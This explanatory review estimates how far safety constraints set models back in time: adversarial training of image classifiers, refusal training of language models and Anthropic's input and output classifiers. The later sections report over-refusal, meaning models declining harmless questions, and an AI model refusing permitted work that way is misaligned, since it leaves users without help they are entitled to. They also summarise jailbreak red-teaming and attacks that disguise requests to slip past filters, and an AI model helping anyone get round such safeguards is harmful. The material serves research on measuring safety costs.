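CIFAR-10 is also the main test for robust classifiers. An ordinary classifier can label almost every photograph in it correctly and still mislabel them after pixel changes that people barely notice. An attacker can find these changes by computing how the classifier responds to each pixel. The altered images are called adversarial examples.

A robust classifier has two scores, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, and each gives a different lag.

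### Adversarial training

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another. The attacker's problem is to find the allowed change that raises the classifier's error most. The developer's problem is to choose parameters that keep the error low even after that change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used for DP-SGD is

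min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, w the parameters of the classifier f, and L the error. The change δ has one entry for each colour value in the image, and no entry may exceed a fixed limit.

Solving the attacker's problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate the answer with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

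1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Compute a gradient for the pixels instead of the parameters. It shows which way to move each colour value to raise the error.
3. Move every colour value a small step in that direction.
4. Cut back any total change that exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times in all, then update the parameters.

Many developers, including Bartoldson and colleagues, train on a combined error known as TRADES:

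error on the original image + β · (difference between the answers for the original and the altered image)

A larger β makes the classifier's predictions more stable under attack but gives less weight to classifying the original image correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

The attack has to run again for every image in every batch, so training takes a lot of computation. The next table gives their count of the work in one training step, measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network on an image.

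| Part of the step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack | – | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | – | 20 |
| Computing the error | 1 | 2 |
| Computing the gradient for the parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Adversarial training takes nine times as much compute per step. If that were the whole compute penalty, the formula L = ln k / ln g would give a lag of about one year when the frontier grows tenfold a year, and two years when it grows threefold. The measured lags are much longer. Robust classifiers also need more data and larger networks, and they are still less accurate.

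Faster attacks can reduce the compute needed for each training step. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tested a fast form of adversarial training on a small network. The fast method reached 50.4 percent robust accuracy, within 0.1 points of the multi-step method, but without an added safeguard it collapsed in about half the runs. The result is weak evidence about the best robust classifiers, which score more than 20 points higher.

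### The standard test and its record

Each pixel in CIFAR-10 has three colour values between 0 and 255. The standard test lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, or about 3 percent of the range, which is written as 8/255. Researchers run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks.

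Testing defences against a fixed set of attacks matters because a defence can look strong merely by making gradients less useful to the attacker. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, excludes some types of defence for this reason.

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier with 44 percent robust accuracy on this test. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that six years later the record was 71 percent, set by ShengYun Peng and colleagues. Much of the later progress came from synthetic data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers added millions more from image generators.

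Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy to 73.71 percent in April 2024. Two months later, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter at many points inside the same classifier. When an internal signal is close to its usual average, the filter replaces it with that average. Such small variations contribute little to a correct answer, but an attacker can exploit them. The filter raised robust accuracy to 75.28 percent and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also hides gradients, which can make a defence look better than it is. Attacks they designed for the filter reduced the gain slightly.

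The ranking has hardly moved since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found in July 2026 that the newest classifier on RobustBench dated from 2024 and that 75.28 percent was still the best score. Two papers from 2026 report higher figures, but neither used the standard test:

- Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of the Bartoldson classifier and reports 76.4 percent, up from 74.1 percent for the original. The evaluation used Wang's own attack procedure. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7 to 91.9 percent.
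- Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.6 percent without any adversarial training, from a network of coupled oscillators that starts in a random state. Random networks need a different version of AutoAttack, and Habibi and colleagues say that their figure is not directly comparable with the ranking. Their clean accuracy is also lower than that of large adversarially trained classifiers.

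The second result would matter most for the lag if it held under stronger attacks, because this network took far less compute to train. But its robustness is fragile. When Habibi and colleagues increased the oscillators' dimension from two to four, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell sharply.

### Two lags for one classifier

The best classifier Bartoldson and colleagues trained, a Wide-ResNet, had 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. One can date either figure by finding the year when ordinary classifiers first reached that accuracy on the same benchmark.

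Ordinary classifiers had a clean accuracy of 88.8 percent in 2012, and the original Wide-ResNet reached 96.0 percent in 2016, so ordinary classifiers passed 93.68 percent between those years. The lag in clean accuracy is therefore 8 to 12 years.

The lag depends heavily on the choice of record. Bunzel's year-by-year list would cut it to five years, because the best ordinary result on that list is 93.57 percent up to 2018 and 99.37 percent in 2019, which would put the matching model in 2019. But the list omits the 2016 Wide-ResNet, which Bunzel uses elsewhere in the same paper, and it comes from a website whose entries other people have trimmed.

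The date is clearer for robust accuracy, because ordinary classifiers passed both 66 and 78.9 percent in 2010 and so passed 73.71 percent that year. The lag in robust accuracy is about 14 years.

The attack lowers this classifier's accuracy by 20 points, but this adds only two to six years to the lag because ordinary classifiers improved quickly after 2010.

The clean lag measures how outdated the classifier is when nobody attacks it. This is the ordinary meaning of a capability lag, since both classifiers are tested on the same photographs. The robust lag compares a classifier under attack with an older one that nobody is attacking, so it measures how far researchers are from making attacks harmless, not the capability lost to the constraint.

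If both classifiers face the attack, the robust one is more accurate than every ordinary classifier, whatever its date, so there is no matching model. Habibi and colleagues tested an ordinary network under attack and found almost no robust accuracy.

A developer who expects some attacks needs both scores. Suppose attackers alter a share p of the images, and an ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of the others right but none of the altered ones. The two classifiers are equally accurate overall when

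93.68 − 19.97p = 99.5 − 99.5p

which gives p ≈ 0.07. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes if attackers alter more than about 7 percent of the images.

Part of the clean lag comes from an old architecture rather than from robustness. Most researchers in this field still use the Wide-ResNet design from 2016, and an ordinary Wide-ResNet with 96.0 percent accuracy would itself have been about eight years behind in 2024. Subtracting those eight years, as with VaultGemma and its counterpart, leaves at most four years for robustness. This may be too low, because the robust classifier trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the 2016 network didn't have. An unconstrained counterpart trained on the same images might have scored higher.

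Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found a larger average loss in clean accuracy, 7.6 percentage points. The ten most robust classifiers have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65 percent, only 5.85 points below the best ordinary result of any design.

The accuracy gap in points and the lag in years again changed differently over time. In 2019, new robust classifiers averaged 87.0 percent clean accuracy, 12.4 points below the best ordinary result. In 2023, they averaged 93.2 percent, and the gap had roughly halved to 6.3 points. The average lag in clean accuracy did not shrink. It was about 7 years in 2019 and between 7 and 11 years in 2023.

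The robust lag clearly grew:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Ordinary classifiers got there in | Robust lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 44% | 2009 or 2010 | about 8 years |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.1% | 2010 | about 13 years |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, April 2024 | 73.7% | 2010 | about 14 years |
| Amini and colleagues, June 2024 | 75.3% | 2010 | about 14 years |

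The first lag could not have been much longer than 8 years, because CIFAR-10 dates only from 2009. Robust accuracy rose by 31 points in seven years, but ordinary classifiers had made the same gain within about a year. Because no new record has been set on the standard test, the date when ordinary classifiers reached the best robust accuracy is now about 16 years in the past.

### How much extra compute helps

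Debenedetti and colleagues asked how much longer added compute could keep raising robust accuracy. They trained 320 robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. The networks had between 36 million and 266 million parameters. They also varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the length of training, the form of the error, and whether to add a million synthetic images.

They sorted the runs into 19 groups by compute, picked the most robust classifier in each group, and fitted the equation

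robust accuracy = C · compute^α

The exponent α was 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise it from 60 percent to 61.4 percent. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that compute helps robust training much less than ordinary training, relying on earlier work for the ordinary results. The small exponent is not enough evidence by itself, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. An ordinary classifier that improves from 96.0 to 99.5 percent accuracy eliminates seven-eighths of its errors, but its accuracy rises by a factor of only 1.04. Still, the robust gain is small by either measure, since ten times the compute reduces the error rate only from 40 to 38.6 percent.

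The equation also describes only one set of methods, not robust training in general. The best classifier in the study scored 60.14 percent. Reaching 73.71 percent at an exponent of 0.01 would take several hundred million times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues reached that score a few months later with far more synthetic data and better settings. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that classifiers gained more from extra compute when trained on synthetic images.

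Small differences in set-up can outweigh large differences in compute. When the researchers rebuilt an earlier classifier by Sven Gowal and colleagues, they measured 59.92 percent instead of the published 63.58 percent and could not find the cause. By their equation, closing that gap would take more than a hundredfold increase in compute. They ran most settings only once and gave no error ranges.

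Bartoldson and colleagues designed their study to include the amount and quality of synthetic data. They trained Wide-ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images from seven generators. They then fitted a scaling law:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. More realistic images lower E, the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become.

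The law showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their compute. With good synthetic images, a developer should increase network size and the amount of data at about the same rate. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59 percent, compared with 70.69 percent for the previous design, which used the same compute but had 267 million parameters. Some of the lag in robust classifiers before 2024 therefore came from poor settings, as it did in private training.

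The classifier that scored 73.71 percent sorts thumbnail-sized pictures into ten classes. Training it took more than 10²¹ operations, roughly as many as training GPT-2, and used 500 million images, 300 million of them unique.

More training data also improves certified classifiers, which come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter their answer on a given image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such classifiers, cites a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy. According to the review, developers probably cannot rely on this indefinitely, since each further gain needs another doubling.

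### A ceiling near 90 percent

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which is about 15,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. On 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, it would take some 3,000 years. If the compute used for the best robust classifier grew fivefold a year from 10²¹ operations, it would reach 10³⁰ after about 13 years.

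This is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, so the researchers looked for independent evidence of the limit. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images wrong, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those images. Assuming that they would all have got the other 7,371 right, the people's average accuracy was 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's was 85.31 percent.

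People failed on many of these images because the attack had changed what they showed. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fit. On 39 percent of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A classifier that matched human perception exactly would lose points on such images.

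The match between the two estimates is less exact than it looks. All three people who judged the images belonged to the research team. They also misjudged more than a tenth of the same images before any alteration, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The attacker also designed the changes to fool the classifier, and changes designed to fool people might do so more often.

If robust accuracy had even an approximate ceiling, the lag in years would grow by a year every year once classifiers reached it, even if robust training took no extra resources. Ordinary classifiers passed 90 percent between 2012 and 2016, so if robust accuracy can never exceed 90 percent, no robust classifier will ever have a matching date later than 2016. The best possible robust classifier would have a lag of at least 14 years if released in 2030 and at least 24 if released in 2040.

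Above the ceiling, the compute penalty fails in a different way. No amount of compute gives the robust classifier the required accuracy, so k has no finite value and the formula cannot give a lag. Private training on a fixed dataset also stops improving, but the developer can collect more data. The test sets the robust classifier's ceiling, so only a change to the test can raise it.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving out the invalid images. On the remaining 9,273, their classifier scores 79.49 percent, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46 percent. Ordinary classifiers passed 79.49 percent between 2010 and 2011, so the robust classifiers' lag falls only from about 14 years to 13. Leaving out the images would matter more later, because robust classifiers could improve to a level that ordinary ones reached in about 2016.

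The correction is limited because its list of invalid images comes from attacks on one classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as classifiers improve, and researchers would have to redo the human check for each new record.

The ceiling applies to robust accuracy. The clean lag has no such limit, since the label of an unaltered photograph does not change.

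### ImageNet and language models

On ImageNet, the standard test allows changes half as large, up to 4/255. Before MeanSparse, the best robust classifier had 59.56 percent robust accuracy and 78.92 percent clean accuracy. MeanSparse, a filter from Amini and colleagues, raised robust accuracy to 62.12 percent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Bunzel's list has ordinary classifiers at 80.62 percent accuracy in 2018 and 91.0 percent in 2022. The best robust classifier in 2024 was therefore at least six years behind in accuracy on clean images. The lag may be longer, because this list could omit early results, as the CIFAR-10 list does. The list's lowest accuracy is too high to show when ordinary classifiers reached 62 percent, so it can't be used to calculate the lag for a robust accuracy of 62 percent.

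The clean loss varies a great deal between tests. The next table compares the most robust classifier on each with the best ordinary result.

| Test | Classes | Limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

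With the same limit and the same number of training photographs, going from 10 to 100 classes raises the loss from 6 points to 21. A lag measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore underestimate the lag for a classifier that has to tell many similar things apart.

The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers rose steadily, from 62.6 percent for those from 2019 to 77.4 percent for those from 2024. Over the same years, their average gap to the best ordinary classifier fell from 25 percentage points to 14. The 30 robust ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's study averaged 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design. Other differences, such as design and extra training data, therefore explain about half of their gap to the best ordinary classifier.

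Neither scaling study trained a language model, so they leave open whether a larger one becomes more robust through size alone or only through adversarial training. Their numbers also do not carry over directly, because text has no equivalent of a limit of 8/255 per colour value. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several works that discuss whether making large models robust would be difficult or even futile, and the compute required is one reason for the doubt. If the ninefold increase in compute per step did apply, adversarial training throughout a run of GPT-5's estimated size would raise the total from 6.6 × 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute that grows fivefold a year would take about 16 months to cover the difference.

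## Refusal training and request filters in language models

An attack on an image classifier makes it give a wrong answer, but developers of language models also worry about correct answers to harmful requests. They can train the model to refuse these requests, or add filters, which are separate programs that block or redirect them. Refusal training changes the model and can make it worse at unrelated tasks, while a filter affects only the requests it catches.

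### How refusal training works

Much refusal training builds on the recipe for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. People write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People rank the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer.
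3. The model answers 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model using human rankings of its answers. It teaches refusal if the prompts include harmful requests and people prefer the answers that decline them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. In some conversations, paid workers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one.

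Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as training goals. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, because a response such as a detailed plan for a bank robbery is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to score helpful answers higher for ordinary requests and polite refusals higher for harmful ones.

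Researchers who study reasoning models often use only the first step, with harmful requests paired with safe responses.

Refusal training can reduce a model's capability in three ways. The model may lose skill, because training changes parameters that it also needs for mathematics or translation. It may over-refuse, declining some harmless requests that it has the skill to answer. In a reasoning model, training may also change how long the model works on a problem. It may learn to stop early on hard problems too if the safety examples contain only a line or two of reasoning, or to use more compute per answer if they contain long deliberation.

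### Early results

The InstructGPT losses that Leike counted as a performance tax were on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of these losses by mixing in ordinary text during training, and people liked the answers just as much.

On tasks that customers submitted, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's training therefore improved answers on these tasks more than making the model over 100 times larger did, though it also lowered performance on some benchmarks.

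Bai and colleagues compared models of different sizes before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Without worked examples, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. With examples, they did as well as before. Bai and colleagues warn that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

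OpenAI found almost no average change in GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0 percent after it. Single exams moved much more:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
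| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this movement is probably chance, since a single exam has few questions. But scores in particular subjects can fall by five or more points even when the average change is near zero.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of refusals because they compare a raw model with a finished assistant, so any gains from learning to follow instructions offset any losses from learning to refuse. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's training included no separate effort to make it harmless. A better unconstrained baseline is a helpful-only model, which gets the same helpfulness training but no refusal training. Anthropic has such models and uses them to write training data for its filters.

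### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of refusal training by testing a model before and after it. The model, s1.1-32B, is an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had made it by training an ordinary assistant, Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems. Huang and colleagues then trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

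They tried two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, which they built, each response has a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the model reasons at length before it responds.

The tests were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Another model judged the safety of the answers to 1,000 harmful questions. All figures are percentages.

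| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the model's reasoning score in half, to below that of the assistant the model was made from. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. The ten-point fall on AIME24 amounts to three questions.

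Two other models made from Qwen-32B-Instruct gave different results on GPQA. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by one point and LIMO-32B's by eight. LIMO became no safer, since its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so their style was close to its own.

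### Recipes that keep the reasoning

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model on a safety dataset, they had that model rewrite the dataset's reasoning and responses in its own words. They kept the original passage where the rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

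Training s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on the original DirectRefusal data cut its average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. With the rewritten data, the average fell only to 48.7 percent, and the model still gave safe responses to 96.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.5 percent after training on the original data. For s1.1-32B, on a slightly different set of tests, the average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 percent with the original data and to 60.1 percent with the rewritten data.

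In another test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 percent when none were rewritten to 66.4 percent when all were. In a separate series in the same paper, accuracy was 16.4 percent in what appears to be the same setting with no rewriting, so results may vary a good deal between runs.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* that refusal training need not harm reasoning. They trained four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers, varying the reasoning in the safe responses. They then tested the models on mathematics, programming, 50 harmful questions and 150 harmless ones. They asked each harmful question directly and also used two attack methods that disguised it or argued for an answer. The next table averages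 their results over the four models.

| Reasoning in the safe responses | Reasoning score | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.8% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Copied from DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0% | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Copied, after a prompt to consider risks | 65.1% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Copied, after a prompt to refuse without hesitation | 62.7% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
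| Short | 63.7% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| A checklist of types of harm | 64.1% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| None | 56.0% | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Training on reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1 with no special prompt made the models only slightly safer, because that reasoning often went back and forth over details such as a role the user had assigned. The next four recipes cut successful attacks by at least four-fifths and changed the average reasoning score by about two points or less. Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, so a developer doesn't have to make the model reason at length about every request.

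Leaving out the reasoning altogether lowered scores the most, but unevenly. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9 percent, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on MATH500 fell from 92.2 to 52.2 percent, but its programming score rose slightly. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score did not fall.

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different learning rates. Zhang and colleagues found that a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance and that higher rates clearly harmed reasoning. Huang and colleagues used 0.00005, ten times that rate, as did Xie and colleagues in most of their experiments. Much of the measured safety tax may therefore come from overly large updates, which would damage the model whatever it was being trained to do.

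One of Xie's experiments supports this. It used QLoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, with a learning rate of 0.00001. With the rewritten data, s1.1-7B scored 98.7 percent on safety and 59.2 percent on reasoning, slightly above its reasoning score before safety training. The same method did not change the safety scores when used with the original data, so the gentler training improved safety only when combined with the rewriting.

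### Over-refusal

Reasoning benchmarks can miss over-refusal because they contain almost nothing that a model might mistake for a harmful request. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. s1.1-7B refused none of these questions before safety training, but answered only 49.8 percent of them after training on the original DirectRefusal data.

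Teaching a model to refuse takes very little data, but teaching it when not to refuse takes more. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three datasets, and its average safety score rose from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent. The model answered 81.2 percent of the XSTest questions when trained on 959 examples from one dataset, R1-ACT, which also covers harmless requests, but 43.8 percent when trained on ten examples, all of them harmful.

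Adding a small number of harmless examples to refusal training reduces unnecessary refusals. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless questions, the 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7 percent of the harmless test questions. Including them lowered refusals to 12 percent or less, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from at most 2 percent to between 4 and 7 percent.

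Larger models do not seem to over-refuse less. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people, and 47 as benign. Models trained as assistants refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones, and the researchers used the difference of 11.5 points as their measure of excess refusal.

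Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and excess refusal was 0.17 (p = 0.52). With so few models, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.6. This rules out a strong tendency for larger models to refuse less, but not a moderate tendency in either direction.

Zahraei and colleagues also found that the models often still encoded the information they refused to give. The researchers measured the probabilities a model assigned to each possible survey answer at the moment it refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real survey, these probabilities scored 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for sensitive questions the models did answer. In OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 percent over three stages of training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate.

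Some developers may want a model to stay out of disputes about religion or sexuality, so whether such a refusal is a fault depends on the developer's aims. Training has hidden the model's ability to answer rather than removed it, since a prompt that asked how an average citizen would respond recovered some of the missing answers.

### Converting a loss into a lag

The results in *Safety Tax* allow a rough conversion into time, because they include an earlier model from the same family. Alibaba released Qwen-32B-Instruct in September 2024, and s1.1-32B followed in February 2025, five months later. If progress between the two was steady, the lag is

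lag = G · (U − S) / (U − O)

where G is the time between the two models, U is the score of the newer model without safety training, S is its score with safety training, and O is the score of the older model. For SafeChain this gives

5 × (63.4 − 56.3) / (63.4 − 40.8) ≈ 1.6 months

With DirectRefusal, the model scored lower than the older model, so it lags by more than five months. Finding the exact lag would require scores for an even older model.

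The older model is an imperfect baseline because it also had safety training. It gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the harmful questions, compared with 30.8 percent for the SafeChain model. An unconstrained model from September 2024 might have scored higher, which would make the lags longer.

The choice of recipe affects the lag even more. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B and its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 40.2 percent. The next table uses the same assumed five-month gap between the two models.

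| Safety training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning score | Safety score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | none |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | more than 5 months |
| STAR-1, a more carefully reasoned dataset | 40.7% | 98.4% | 4.9 months |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 2.6 months |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten, with QLoRA | 59.2% | 98.7% | none |

All four trained models are about equally safe on these tests, but their lags range from zero to more than five months. A lag measured for refusal training therefore applies only to one recipe used on one model, not to safety in general.

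Even the same training recipe can give different lags. Huang and Xie both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate. The model's MATH500 score fell from 91.6 to 48.8 percent in Huang's experiment and from 92.6 to 74.4 percent in Xie's. On the three tests the experiments share, Huang's trained model averages 32.5 percent and Xie's 43.3, while the older Qwen model averages 40.8. If the older model would have scored the same in both experiments, Huang's result implies a lag of more than five months and Xie's a lag of less than five.

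The lag also depends on the kind of request. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B was 0.6 months behind on GPQA, 1.3 months on MATH500 and 2.4 months on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lag cannot be calculated on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, because even without safety training s1.1-7B scored 28.7 percent, half its predecessor's score. The tests cut off each answer at 5,000 tokens, and the newer model may have reached that limit before finishing.

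Over-refusal is even harder to convert into years of lost progress. A model that declines half of the prompts in XSTest but answers everything else as well as it can doesn't resemble any older model. It fails on questions that sound harmful, including very easy ones, whereas older, weaker models failed on hard questions.

### Filters around the model

A developer can check a model's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is not. High-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but help with purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers that follow or break the rules, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks each request, and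 the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

The main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to find one and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. That early system refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later version blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, and increased the compute for running the model by 23.7 percent.

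Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the check on requests with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which made attacks harder but took 50 percent more computation than the earlier system. They then added a first stage that takes much less computation. It uses internal signals that the main model produces as it writes, which the developers would otherwise discard. A probe, a very simple classifier, checks these signals for signs of harmful content. The larger classifier examines the conversation only if the probe finds some.

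A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers could make the probe very sensitive. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 percent extra compute. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

In Leike's unit, the extra compute would be a tax of 23.7 percent for the first system and 1 percent for the second. Converting it into time requires an assumption about how fast the cost of running a model of a given ability falls. If that cost falls to a third of its level each year, the first system's overhead equals ln 1.237 / ln 3 ≈ 0.19 years, or about ten weeks, and the second's equals about three days. This is a lag in price, since a user who pays the difference gets the full ability of the current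 model.

Attackers lose much more of the model's capability than ordinary users do. To get past the older filters, they had to break up their questions or disguise the answers, which made the model worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. They caution that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

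### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker substitute

Anthropic extended its filters when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations may use. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

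This design suits a measurement in years better than a refusal does, because the user still gets an answer and the substitute has a release date. The average lag is

average lag = share of requests diverted × age gap between the models

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. TechYes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos* dates the launch of Opus 4.8 to the month before, so Opus 4.8 was about one month older. The average lag was therefore at most 0.05 × 30 days, or 1.5 days. The share of requests that triggered the safeguards was probably smaller, since a session counts if even one of its requests is flagged.

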